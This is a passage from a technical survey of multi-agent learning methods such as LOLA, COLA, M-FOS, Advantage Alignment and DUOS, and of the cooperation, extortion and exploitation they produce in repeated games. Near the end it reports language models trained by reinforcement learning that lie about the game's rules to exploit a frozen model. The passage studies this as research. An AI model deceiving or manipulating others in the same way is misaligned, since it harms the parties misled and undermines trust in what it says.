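Meulemans and colleagues had earlier obtained cooperation from a different mixture. Their pool contains learning-aware agents and naive learners. In the exactly solvable game, a learning-aware agent's update is a weighted average of two gradients:

$$\lambda\,\nabla J_{\text{naive}}+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla J_{\text{aware}}$$

In the mixed pool, a learning-aware agent gets gradients from two kinds of co-player. The gradient from playing naive learners includes the agent's effect on their later updates, and it pushes the agent away from defection and towards extortion. The gradient from playing another learning-aware agent pushes an extortioner towards cooperation. Over 32 seeds, learning-aware agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other, while those in a pool without naive learners stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners,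 no agent can watch another one learn, so the gradient doesn't capture that defecting now makes a co-player defect later, or that reciprocity would make the co-player cooperate.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary iterated game but not of the game with a mixed population, because a defector can gain by rewarding naive learners for cooperating. To test whether this incentive is strong enough to move agents away from defection, Meulemans and colleagues started them close to pure defection. Over eight seeds, the agents learned to cooperate. They soon learned to shape the naive learners, but took longer to cooperate fully with one another, because shaping gives little reason to cooperate in the first round. Once both agents responded to cooperation, playing each other gave them that reason, and cooperation rose abruptly.

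Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of this pool either. Agents that started from it moved to policies that taught naive learners to cooperate faster over 20 learning steps, but the agents still cooperated fully with each other. As in the tabular pool, capable learners cooperate with each other while treating weaker ones more harshly.

Recurrent networks trained with COALA-PG, which corrects the gradient for batched updates, showed the same pattern over five seeds. The pool contained four learning-aware agents and ten naive learners. A learning-aware agent met a naive learner 75% of the time and was not told which kind of co-player it faced. The learning-aware agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with one another, but they defected when the naive learners were removed. They also defected in the mixed pool when trained with M-FOS or with a gradient that ignores batching. A mixed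 pool is therefore not enough to produce cooperation if the training method loses the signal that rewards shaping.

### Did the pool simply teach conditional cooperation?

The results of Weis and colleagues may have a simpler explanation. Some of the random tabular agents reciprocate, and a learner does best against them by cooperating. It may therefore learn to cooperate with co-players that reciprocate and defect against the rest. When two such learners meet, each may recognise the other as a reciprocator and cooperate, without either having extorted the other.

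Both ablations are compatible with this account. Without tabular agents, the learners have nobody to learn the rule from. With labels, they can learn it for tabular agents and ignore it when they face another learner. The ablations do rule out the possibility that the algorithms reach cooperation by themselves, or that games against tabular agents help merely by adding variety to the training data. They also show that cooperation requires learners to be unable to tell in advance which kind of co-player they have met, but this account and the other explanation both predict that.

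A learner that defects first and cooperates later may be trying to extort its co-player, or it may be testing whether the co-player retaliates before settling on a reply, so the opening moves don't show whether extortion led to cooperation either. Steps 1 to 3 show that each part of the extortion account can occur: networks trained on varied co-players adapt within an episode, a new agent can extort such a network, and two extortioners can become cooperative. But the researchers set up each of these situations separately, so the agents in the mixed pool may have reached cooperation in another way.

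Some evidence counts against the simpler explanation. Constant defection scores higher than constant cooperation against the great majority of the tabular agents, so training against most of the pool favors defection, at least as a first move. Two learners that open by defecting could easily mistake each other for unconditional defectors. The experiments with naive learners are stronger evidence because their pool contains no ready-made reciprocators to learn from. The naive networks initially cooperate or defect with equal probability in every round, whatever their co-player did. Conditional cooperation increases reward there because it changes the policy the naive learner learns. This shows that cooperation can arise from shaping, but not that it did so in the tabular pool.

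Two further tests would help distinguish between the explanations. The first is to let two of the Step 1 networks, which trained only against tabular agents, play each other without further training. If they already cooperate, the pool alone is enough to produce cooperation. The second is to save copies of the learners throughout mixed-pool training and estimate their extortion factors against scripted co-players. If cooperation arises through mutual extortion, the factor should rise above 1 before the learners begin to cooperate with each other, then fall back towards 1. If the learners learn conditional cooperation directly from the pool, there's no reason to expect such a peak.

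Removing all reciprocators from the pool would be a poor test, because it would also remove the learners' need to infer anything about their co-player. Defection would nearly always be the best response to the remaining tabular agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the co-players that make inference worthwhile are largely the same ones that reward conditional cooperation.

### Where predictive learners come to rest

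PPI's repeated retraining creates a loop. The network determines how the agent plays, the agent's play determines the data, and the data determine the next network. Weis and colleagues call a resting point of this loop a predictive equilibrium. If θ* stands for the weights of all the agents together, each agent i must satisfy

$$\theta_i^*\in\arg\min_{\theta_i}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(h_i;\theta^*)\,\|\,p_{\theta_i}(h_i)\big)$$

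P is the true distribution of the histories hᵢ that agent i sees when everyone plays according to θ*, and p is the distribution that its network predicts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. At a predictive equilibrium, no agent could predict the games better by changing its own weights, as long as the games stay the same.

A point like this need not exist for ordinary networks, because a small change in the data can change the best weights abruptly. Weis and colleagues therefore prove three weaker results. A local predictive equilibrium, where no small change of weights improves the predictions, exists if the set of possible weights is closed, bounded and convex and the gradient changes continuously with the weights. The proof treats a training step as a continuous map from this set to itself, and by Brouwer's theorem every such map leaves at least one point unchanged.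 A full equilibrium exists under similar conditions if agents may choose their weights at random. One also exists without randomising if any mixture of two predictions the network can make is itself a prediction it can make, a condition that large networks approximate.

None of these theorems is about how much reward the agents receive. Suppose two agents always defect and each predicts this with certainty. Their predictions are perfect, so there are no errors for training to correct. PPI only reweights the predicted probabilities of the agent's actions, so a probability of 0 for cooperating stays 0. Mutual defection is therefore a predictive equilibrium. By the same argument, so is any other pair of deterministic policies, even one in which one agent always cooperates and the other always defects.

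Weis and colleagues also relate these points to the subjective embedded equilibrium from *Embedded universal predictive intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the framework that inspired PPI. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own model of the world. The model is accurate about everything that happens, but it may be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects may believe that cooperating would be punished forever, and it never collects the evidence that would correct this belief. Weis and colleagues prove that a predictive equilibrium with perfect predictions is consistent with a subjective embedded one. Their proof relies on the model being allowed to be wrong about untaken actions, since it assumes the lowest possible reward after each of them.

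In practice, a network gives every action at least a small probability, so an agent can leave mutual defection, but slowly. If it cooperates with probability 1% and cooperation scores 10 points more than defection in its simulations, one phase of PPI raises the probability only to about 1.1%. Whether cooperation scores higher depends on whether the network predicts that the co-player will respond. The games between tabular agents used for pretraining still make up a quarter of the network's data at the end of training, which may help it keep predicting a response. The theorems don't show that training converges, or that it is more likely to reach cooperative resting points than others, so evidence for either has to come from the experiments.

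### Fast and slow learners in a large population

Wolfe and Plotkin asked whether cooperation can emerge among naive learners alone. They simulated 2,500 learners with strategies p and q drawn at random. At each step, every learner played all the others, and then all of them simultaneously followed the exact gradient of their average payoff. The simulation kept each probability between 0.001 and 0.999. The payoffs were half as large as those used here, which does not change the reciprocity threshold of one half.

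When all the learners had the same learning rate, 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates were spread uniformly between 0.01 and 0.39, which kept the average at 0.2, the population moved to generous tit-for-tat, with p close to 1 and q close to one half. Nothing else differed between the two populations. In both, no learner anticipated another's learning or followed a fixed policy.

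In both cases, the learners first stopped forgiving defections, so q fell to its minimum for everyone. The fast learners also lost most of their reciprocity. The slow learners' policies had hardly changed by the time most of the others were defecting. Against a population of defectors, the gradient lowers q about 999 times as fast as p, so the slow learners became unforgiving but continued to reciprocate cooperation. The formula for an extortioner's reciprocity implies that a learner with q = 0 and p between one half and 1 is an extortioner with factor (2 − p)/(2p − 1). At this stage, the population therefore consisted mainly of defectors and policies very close to extortion or tit-for-tat.

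The outcome then depended on how much reciprocity remained. The population with equal rates had a higher average p at this point, but its most reciprocal members were less reciprocal than those in the other population. The most reciprocal players matter more than the average because two of them can sustain cooperation for a long time. For a player with a degree of reciprocity of 0.9, one co-player with the same degree outweighs 42 unconditional defectors in the gradient.

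Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed this by switching the learning rates at that point. The population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when they gave everyone the same, sufficiently low rate, and the population that started with equal rates still ended in defection when they gave it varied ones. They also proved that reciprocity spreads while q remains at its minimum if the average of (2r − 1)(1 + r) over the population is positive. In a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, this requires slightly more than a third to play tit-for-tat. Neither population met the proved conditions when it first reached this stage, so the evidence for the turn to cooperation comes from the simulation.

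The slow learners play much the same role as the tabular agents in the pool of Weis and colleagues. They barely change compared with the fast learners, so reciprocity remains available until responding to it becomes rewarding. A population of learners can run out of reciprocators, as the one with equal learning rates did, whereas the tabular pool can't because each game draws a new agent.

The resulting cooperation could also recover from disturbances. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 500 simulations with varied learning rates and 500 with equal rates, moving random parts of the population away from generous tit-for-tat. Full reciprocity always returned when the rates varied, but never when they were equal. Convergence was very slow, however. After 25,000 steps, one learner was still trying to exploit the others' forgiveness, and the claim that the population eventually settles is based on a longer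 simulation with a weighted sample of 125 learners.

These learners are much simpler than the networks in the other experiments, since they know the exact gradient and remember only the last move. Wolfe and Plotkin warn that a larger strategy space that includes extortion might change the unforgiving stage, though part of that stage is already close to extortion. With ten learners, the outcome varied from run to run over much of the range of payoffs and learning rates, while with 1,000, the payoffs and learning rates almost fully determined it. Small random errors in the updates could replace varied learning rates in a large population, but two noisy learners still ended in mutual defection.

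## Choosing a method that models the co-player's learning

In a mixed pool, whether learners cooperate depends on which co-players the experimenter includes. The alternative is to model the co-player's learning explicitly. Some methods calculate the co-player's next update, while others have the agent practise with learners until it can influence what they learn. These methods differ mainly in how much the agent has to know about its co-player.

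### LOLA: anticipating one learning step

Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, works with two functions. J(θ, φ) is the agent's expected return when its own parameters are θ and the co-player's are φ, and J′(θ, φ) is the co-player's return. Each update takes three steps:

1. The agent predicts the co-player's next update, treating it as a naive learner with learning rate η: Δφ = η∇J′, where the gradient is with respect to φ.
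2. It evaluates its own return after that update, J(θ, φ + Δφ), instead of before it.
3. It moves θ in the direction that increases this return:

$$\nabla_\theta J+(\nabla_\theta\Delta\phi)^\top\,\nabla_\phi J$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the shaping term, which requires second derivatives because Δφ is itself a gradient.

For example, let the agent cooperate with probability a after the co-player has cooperated and with probability b after it has defected. The co-player cooperates with probability φ whatever happens. The long-run payoffs per round are then

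$$J=2\phi-a\phi-b(1-\phi)\qquad\qquad J'=2\,[a\phi+b(1-\phi)]-\phi$$

and the predicted update is Δφ = η[2(a − b) − 1]. If all three probabilities are 0.5, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both a and b, so a naive learner cooperates less in either case. The shaping term is +4η for a and −4η for b. With η = 0.25, the totals are +0.5 and −1.5, so the agent becomes more like tit-for-tat. If η is below 1/8, the shaping term is too small and both probabilities fall.

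Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents in the endless prisoner's dilemma. On the payoff scale used here, the agents averaged 0.94 a round with exact gradients and 0.83 with gradients estimated from play, while two naive learners averaged 0.02. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the naive learner 0.46. Each player therefore earned more with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever method the other used.

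These agents could read each other's parameters. A LOLA agent without that access can fit a model to the co-player's moves and differentiate through the model instead. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to the true parameters. With fitted models, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

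### How many steps to anticipate

A later version of LOLA simulates M learning steps and differentiates through all of them:

$$\phi_0=\phi,\qquad\phi_{q+1}=\phi_q+\eta\,\nabla_\phi J'(\theta,\phi_q),\qquad\text{gradient}=\frac{d}{d\theta}\,J(\theta,\phi_M)$$

Meulemans and colleagues found that looking further ahead gave worse results. Over 64 random seeds with exact gradients, two agents learned to cooperate when they looked a few steps ahead, but fell into the mutual extortion described earlier when they looked many steps ahead.

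This happens because the simulated learner starts with the parameters of the real co-player, which is also a LOLA agent and tends towards extortion. After a few steps, the simulated learner still plays much like the real co-player, so the gradient includes the incentive to cooperate with an extortioner. After many steps, it has learned to give in to extortion, so the agent optimises its play against a learner that is more submissive than the real co-player.

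Meulemans and colleagues fixed this by adding the ordinary gradient, computed against the co-player's current policy and multiplied by an adjustable weight. This improved rewards with many look-ahead steps. The fix creates the same two incentives as their mixed pool. When they trained recurrent networks with LOLA in that pool, the networks extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, as those trained with COALA-PG did.

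### When the co-player is a LOLA agent too

A LOLA agent predicts its co-player's update by assuming the co-player is a naive learner, so if both players use LOLA, both predictions are wrong. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) studied this inconsistency and whether it explains why LOLA can also push players away from outcomes where naive learners would stably settle.

Their Tandem game shows the failing. The players choose numbers x and y and try to minimise their losses, (x + y)² − 2x for the first and (x + y)² − 2y for the second. Each player benefits from raising its own number, but a large sum increases both losses. Naive learners settle where the sum is 1. At that point, a LOLA agent calculates that if it raises its number, the other will lower its own. When both players use LOLA, both raise their numbers, and neither lowers its number as the other predicted.

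One could correct the prediction by assuming the co-player uses LOLA, then that it uses LOLA against a LOLA agent, and so on. If these higher orders converge, the limit is consistent, meaning each agent's prediction matches what the other does. But they don't always converge. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate (the assumed learning rate) of 1, for example, the predicted updates roughly double with each order.

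COLA looks for the limit directly. Two neural networks, f₁ and f₂, output the players' updates, and training adjusts them until they satisfy

$$f_1=-\alpha\,\nabla_1 L_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2)\qquad\qquad f_2=-\alpha\,\nabla_2 L_2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2)$$

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses and α is the look-ahead rate. This needs no derivatives beyond the second. Solving the equations for the Tandem game with α = 0.1, and starting both players from the same number, gives these resting points:

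| Update | Sum of the two numbers | Loss for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| Limit of the higher orders | 1.17 | 0.20 |

Consistency reduces the damage here but doesn't remove it. Willi and colleagues prove more generally that consistent updates can fail to preserve stable outcomes, so inconsistency can't fully explain the damage. An agent that accurately predicts how the other will respond still tries to move first and make the other adjust.

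An earlier method, stable opponent shaping (SOS), corrects the LOLA update so that the players provably converge to stable outcomes, but each player still treats the other as naive. According to Willi and colleagues, SOS diverges in one simple game at any look-ahead rate above 1, whereas the linear consistent updates converge there at every rate. In Chicken, where two drivers each hope the other will swerve, SOS agents crashed and COLA agents swerved at high look-ahead rates.

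In the prisoner's dilemma, every method that Willi and colleagues tested learned to defect at a low look-ahead rate, as the threshold in the example above suggests. At a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and earned nearly the best total payoff. But its networks satisfied the consistency equations much less accurately than in the Tandem game, so this result is weak evidence about the value of consistency.

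### The same policy in different parameters

LOLA also depends on how the policies are parameterised. In the example with a, b and φ, the parameters were the probabilities. If the co-player's parameter is instead the log-odds of cooperating, the same learning rate changes φ by only [φ(1 − φ)]² times as much, which is 1/16 at φ = 0.5. With η = 0.25, the shaping term for a then falls from 1 to about 0.06, less than the 0.5 it has to outweigh. Two agents with the same policies and learning rates would therefore learn to reciprocate under one parameterisation and to defect under the other.

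Proximal LOLA, or POLA, measures the size of an update by how much the agent's behaviour changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a version of LOLA designed to be invariant to parameterisation. Each update requires an inner optimisation, which took up to 5,000 steps in a version that Lee and colleagues built for small games. That version estimated the co-player's policy from the co-player's moves. Over 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated little with a copy of itself and less than LOLA did, so invariance alone did not make it better in these short encounters.

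### Treating the whole learning process as one game

The methods so far require a formula for the co-player's learning. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) does without one by treating the co-player's training as a longer game. One move in this game is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. If θₘ and φₘ are the players' policies in episode m, the agent maximises

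$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}J(\theta_m,\phi_m)\right]$$

where the co-player computes each φₘ by its own learning rule, which the agent never sees. An ordinary method such as PPO can solve this problem without differentiating through the co-player's updates.

The agent still needs information to choose its next policy. In games as small as the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS receives the co-player's cooperation probabilities after each episode. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that received only the moves of the last match. In their tournament, where mutual cooperation scores 3 and mutual defection 1, this version averaged 1.73, compared with 1.91 for the version that received the probabilities.

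SHAPER simplifies the design by using a single recurrent network, which keeps its memory from one episode to the next, instead of one network that chooses policies and another that plays. It learns by an evolution strategy, which tries many random variations of the network and moves towards the more successful ones. SHAPER needs only its own observations during play, but training takes a lot of computation. With Lee and colleagues' settings for the small games, training uses about 10 million simulated lifetimes, each a sequence of matches during which the co-player learns.

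M-FOS and SHAPER learn mainly to exploit if they practise only on naive learners. When Lee and colleagues paired the two in the prisoner's dilemma after such training, the methods earned 1.42 and 1.35 a round, much closer to mutual defection than to mutual cooperation. In Chicken, after the same kind of training, they usually crashed into each other. But M-FOS cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma if its training gradually switches to self-play, as described earlier.

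### Advantage Alignment: reciprocity as a correction

Duque and colleagues make two assumptions about the co-player: it tries to maximise its own return, and it chooses actions more often the more return it expects from them. The agent can then encourage a move by making that move pay off for the co-player. If Aₜ is the agent's advantage in round t and A′ₜ the co-player's, Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in the policy gradient with

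$$A^*_t=A_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k\right)A'_t$$

If recent rounds went well for the agent, the sum is large and an action that benefits the co-player becomes more likely, whereas the action becomes less likely if they went badly. The constant β measures how strongly the co-player responds to expected returns, and γ is the discount factor.

A two-round prisoner's dilemma is enough to show this. Suppose both players choose by coin flip, and β and γ are 1. In round 1, averaged over the agent's own coin flip, the agent's advantage is +1 if the co-player cooperated and −1 if it defected. In round 2, if the agent cooperates, its advantage is −0.5 and the co-player's is +1; the signs are reversed if the agent defects.

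| Co-player in round 1 | Agent in round 2 | Agent's own advantage | Alignment term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | −0.5 | (+1) × (+1) = +1 | +0.5 |
| Cooperated | Defects | +0.5 | (+1) × (−1) = −1 | −0.5 |
| Defected | Cooperates | −0.5 | (−1) × (+1) = −1 | −1.5 |
| Defected | Defects | +0.5 | (−1) × (−1) = +1 | +1.5 |

The agent learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, whereas the ordinary gradient favours defection whether the co-player cooperates or defects. This is the same pattern as in the LOLA example. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the parameterisation, LOLA's shaping term also consists of products of the two players' advantages. In round 1 the sum is empty, so the agent has no extra reason to cooperate until the co-player starts to reciprocate.

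The method needs neither the co-player's parameters nor second derivatives, but it needs the co-player's rewards to train a second critic. With more than two players, the correction is a sum with one term for each co-player (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026). *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models, partly because it requires little computation.

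Duque and colleagues report that recurrent networks trained this way played much like tit-for-tat in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, on average over ten seeds. They also tested the method in Commons Harvest, where seven agents each see part of the scene as raw pixels and can destroy the apple supply by overharvesting. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, their best agent scored 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94. They selected the best of ten training runs for this comparison, so a single run would probably score lower.

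The alignment term provably vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so the method avoids the drift LOLA shows in the Tandem game. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium. When both players always defect, the term has no past advantages to multiply, so the method can't lead them out of defection without some exploration.

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the prisoner's dilemma result. That experiment had no public code, and the paper does not give its payoffs, so they rebuilt the method and tried two sets of payoffs. None of their six runs produced the reported policy. A missing detail could explain this as easily as a weakness in the method, but it is safer to reproduce this small result before relying on the large ones.

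### DUOS: learning the update rule

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, replaces the hand-written update with a learned one. After each match, a recurrent network takes a summary of the agent's experience and outputs changes to the log-odds of cooperating in each situation. The summary includes an estimate of the co-player's cooperation rate, calculated as (c + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula used for the belief-based co-player. A separate small network holds the policy. When the learned rule is in use, its inputs don't include the co-player's policy, parameters, rewards or learning rule.

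The rule first trained against a mix of opponents weighted 40% to a copy of itself, 40% to naive learners, 10% to near-constant cooperators and 10% to near-constant defectors. In each of six further rounds, Lee and colleagues trained an exploiter against the current rule, added it to the opponents and continued training the rule. The weights in these rounds were 30% for a copy of itself, 25% for naive learners, 30% for exploiters and 15% for fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

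In the tournament, every pair of methods played lifetimes of 50 matches with 20 rounds each. There was one tournament for each of four small games, plus one for the Coin Game. A method's score was its average reward against the other methods, leaving out self-play. These are the results for the prisoner's dilemma:

| Method | Average score | Against a naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 |
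| LOLA, fitted model | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3.53 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 |
| POLA, fitted model | 1.79 | 3.75 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | – |

DUOS came first although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It would still lead without the naive learner as an opponent, averaging 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83. DUOS came second in matching pennies, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, and third in the Coin Game. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, where it used the rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma, it came third and fifth. It ranks first overall, but only among the four methods that entered all five games.

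In the last match against DUOS, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS got its result by changing its policy over time. It exploited a learner that was slow to change its behavior after cooperation stopped being worthwhile. This differs from extortion because the learner averaged 0.90 a round and could have secured at least 1 by always defecting.

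Training against exploiters had a clear effect only in matching pennies. Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter against the rule and measured how much more it earned than a reference strategy. In matching pennies, this margin fell from 0.376 before the six extra rounds to 0.144 after them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference well within the uncertainty, and the tournament score barely changed. The exploiters alone may not explain the drop in matching pennies, because the extra rounds also added more training and new fixed opponents.

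Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds, and in 99.8% by the final match. But a large share of the training was self-play, which rewarded both copies for their mean payoff. With the payoffs used in the earlier examples, cooperating raises that mean by half a point, even in a single round with no chance of reciprocity. Self-play therefore rewarded cooperation directly, so the result isn't evidence that selfish learners find cooperation.

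Lee and colleagues point out that, for a variant trained only in self-play, the mean payoff gives the correct gradient of one copy's return when both copies share a rule. But changing a shared rule changes both players at once, whereas an independent learner that starts cooperating doesn't thereby make its co-player cooperate. Crediting each copy only with its own payoff would show how much of the cooperation remains.

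DUOS learned no shaping in the Coin Game because its learned rule could only scale an ordinary policy gradient step, and the rule ended up leaving that step unchanged.

### Explicit methods or a diverse pool

The table compares what the methods require and where they have failed. The training lifetimes are for Lee and colleagues' small-game versions of the methods, and the length of a lifetime differs by method.

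| Method | What it must know about the co-player | Main cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters and payoffs, or payoffs and a model fitted to its moves | Second derivatives at every update | Mutual extortion with many look-ahead steps; depends on parameterisation |
| SOS | Parameters and payoffs | As for LOLA | Diverges in a simple game at high look-ahead rates; crashes in Chicken |
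| COLA | Parameters and payoffs | Two update networks for each game | Still disturbs stable outcomes; untested in large games |
| POLA | As for LOLA | An inner optimisation at every update | Little cooperation with itself within 50 matches |
| M-FOS | In small games, its policy after each match; in the Coin Game, its rewards | About 4 million training lifetimes | Overweights the current episode when co-players learn from batches; mainly exploits if trained on naive learners alone |
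| SHAPER | In use, only what it observes in play; in training, learners to practise on | About 10 million training lifetimes | Mainly exploits if trained on naive learners alone |
| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards, during training | A second critic | Failed reproduction in the prisoner's dilemma |
| DUOS | In use, only what it observes in play; in training, exact payoffs and learners to practise on | About 1 million training lifetimes, plus exploiters | No shaping in the Coin Game; shared credit in self-play |

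Weis and colleagues consider explicit methods of this kind unnecessary. An ordinary policy gradient was enough with their mixed pool, and they did not have to supply the co-player's parameters or rewards, choose a look-ahead rate, or assign agents to fast and slow learning. If a varied pool already produces agents that adapt within an episode, a shaping term adds nothing.

The reason to use an explicit method is that a mixed pool has to be well chosen. Weis and colleagues' learners defected when the tabular agents were missing or identified in advance, and the experiments covered only one small game. It's not obvious what would replace a uniform draw of five cooperation probabilities in a larger game. Two LOLA agents, by contrast, learned to cooperate from random starting policies while playing only each other. Results from mixed pools may also be hard to reproduce. Lee and colleagues reimplemented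 COALA-PG without public code and reproduced its exploitation of naive learners, but not the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues had found in a mixed pool.

But only some of the explicit methods avoid dependence on a pool. M-FOS, SHAPER and DUOS all train agents against co-players that the experimenter selects, and the selection affects whether the agents cooperate or exploit. LOLA and its variants instead require the experimenter to choose a look-ahead rate and a number of steps, and the wrong choice leads to defection or mutual extortion. Weis and colleagues have shown that explicit methods aren't needed in their game with their pool, but not that they are unnecessary in general.

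If an experimenter controls both agents and can read their parameters, LOLA with a few look-ahead steps is the easiest way to test whether shaping can produce cooperation in a small game. If only the co-player's rewards are available, Advantage Alignment is the method to try, provided it first works in the prisoner's dilemma. If neither parameters nor rewards are available, the agent has to learn from a pool of co-players. Lee and colleagues' tournament did not include agents trained with Weis and colleagues' method. Adding such agents, trained on several different pools, would test how they compare with the explicit methods and how much the choice of pool matters.

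## Language models as learners and as co-players

The networks in the experiments so far began with random weights and learned only their game. A large language model is already trained when it starts to play. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then post-train it, on demonstrations and often by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions. When it plays a repeated game, its prompt contains the rules and the earlier rounds, and the model writes its next move.

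Weis and colleagues expect their mechanism to extend to language models, which already learn in context and train on diverse tasks and behaviours. Language models may therefore start with the in-context learning that small networks had to acquire by training against the mixed pool. A pretrained language model resembles the PPI network before its first phase of improvement. It can predict the behaviour of many kinds of player, but it has not been rewarded for choosing the best reply to them.

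### Reinforcement learning makes the models greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained language models in three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompt labels the moves A and B and omits the game's name, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the game.

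In the other two games, the players divide goods. In each round of Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Both send a message, then propose at the same time how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to what they asked for. Both see the hands and proposals before the next round. In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without sending messages, and each can see what every item is worth to the other.

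If the player with the losing hand asks for no coins, the other takes all ten and scores 100. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser. By holding back, the loser therefore gives up 5 points and the winner gains 50. Over many rounds, each player gets the losing hand about half the time, so two players who hold back when they lose average 50 points a round, while two who always ask for all ten average 27.5. Ignoring discounting, holding back increases a player's expected total score if it raises by more than 0.1 the probability that the co-player will do the same in one later round. In the prisoner's dilemma used in earlier sections, the threshold was 0.5.

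The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with four to eight billion parameters in self-play, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a policy gradient method without a critic. It compares each result with the average of a group of similar attempts and reinforces the attempts that did better than average. Training changed only small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters.

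All the models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the payoff of mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models became greedy right away. The trained agents in Trust-and-Split truthfully told each other which hand they held, then both asked for all the coins. Piche and colleagues saw no difference when they trained with games of random length, so the known last round doesn't seem to be the cause.

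So a cooperative starting point doesn't protect a model from ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that cooperates whatever its co-player does gives the co-player no reason to cooperate, and in self-play the co-player is the model itself. Before training, an experimenter could measure how strongly a model responds to its co-player by showing it two histories that differ only in the co-player's last move and recording how much its probability of cooperating changes. The low threshold in Trust-and-Split suggests that the change was small there, or that the learning signal was too noisy to reveal it.

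### Exploiting a frozen language model

Piche and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B stayed frozen and ran at low reasoning effort. The learner did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap kept widening. The researchers show this result as reward curves averaged over three seeds and do not give final payoffs. In a single run, a learner trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, began to exploit it after about 150 steps.

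The learners learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B about the rules. When GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the learner held scissors, the learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock. It said the coins were therefore worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in the published example it did arithmetic in its reasoning instead of checking the claim.

This is exploitation, but probably not extortion, because an extorted player does best by giving in, while a player deceived about the rules would do better to ignore the message. A player who asks for all ten coins in every round averages at least 27.5 points, whatever the other player does. If GPT-OSS-120B earned less than that, the learner was using a flaw in the model, as the A2C exploiter may have done against a small network. The message might not work on a newer model or one with more reasoning effort.

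### Advantage Alignment with language models

The researchers then added Advantage Alignment, the correction that favours moves good for the co-player when the agent's own recent rounds have gone well. They had to change how the method estimates advantages, because critics are often unstable in language models. Their version starts K games from the same random seed, so that all of them have the same hands or item values, and compares each game with the others:

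$$A_t^{(k)}=G_t^{(k)}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k}G_t^{(m)}$$

Here G is an agent's discounted return from round t onwards in game k. The formula requires only complete games, whereas sampling several continuations from every point in every conversation would take far too much computation. But the games in a group diverge after the first round, so the formula may compare round 7 of a hostile game with round 7 of a friendly one. Its baseline is therefore rougher than the one a good critic would give.

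The researchers also added a buffer of past agents. In half of its training games, the learner plays an earlier version of itself, which takes little space to store as a LoRA adapter. Training still requires the co-player's advantages, so the method can't be used against an outside party whose rewards are hidden. Once trained, the agent needs only its own observations to act.

The table gives average points per round for the Qwen model over eight seeds, with the first-named player's payoff first. The cooperators and defectors in Split No-Comm follow fixed rules. Those in Trust-and-Split are models trained with GRPO. The cooperators were trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and the defectors on their own reward.

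| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

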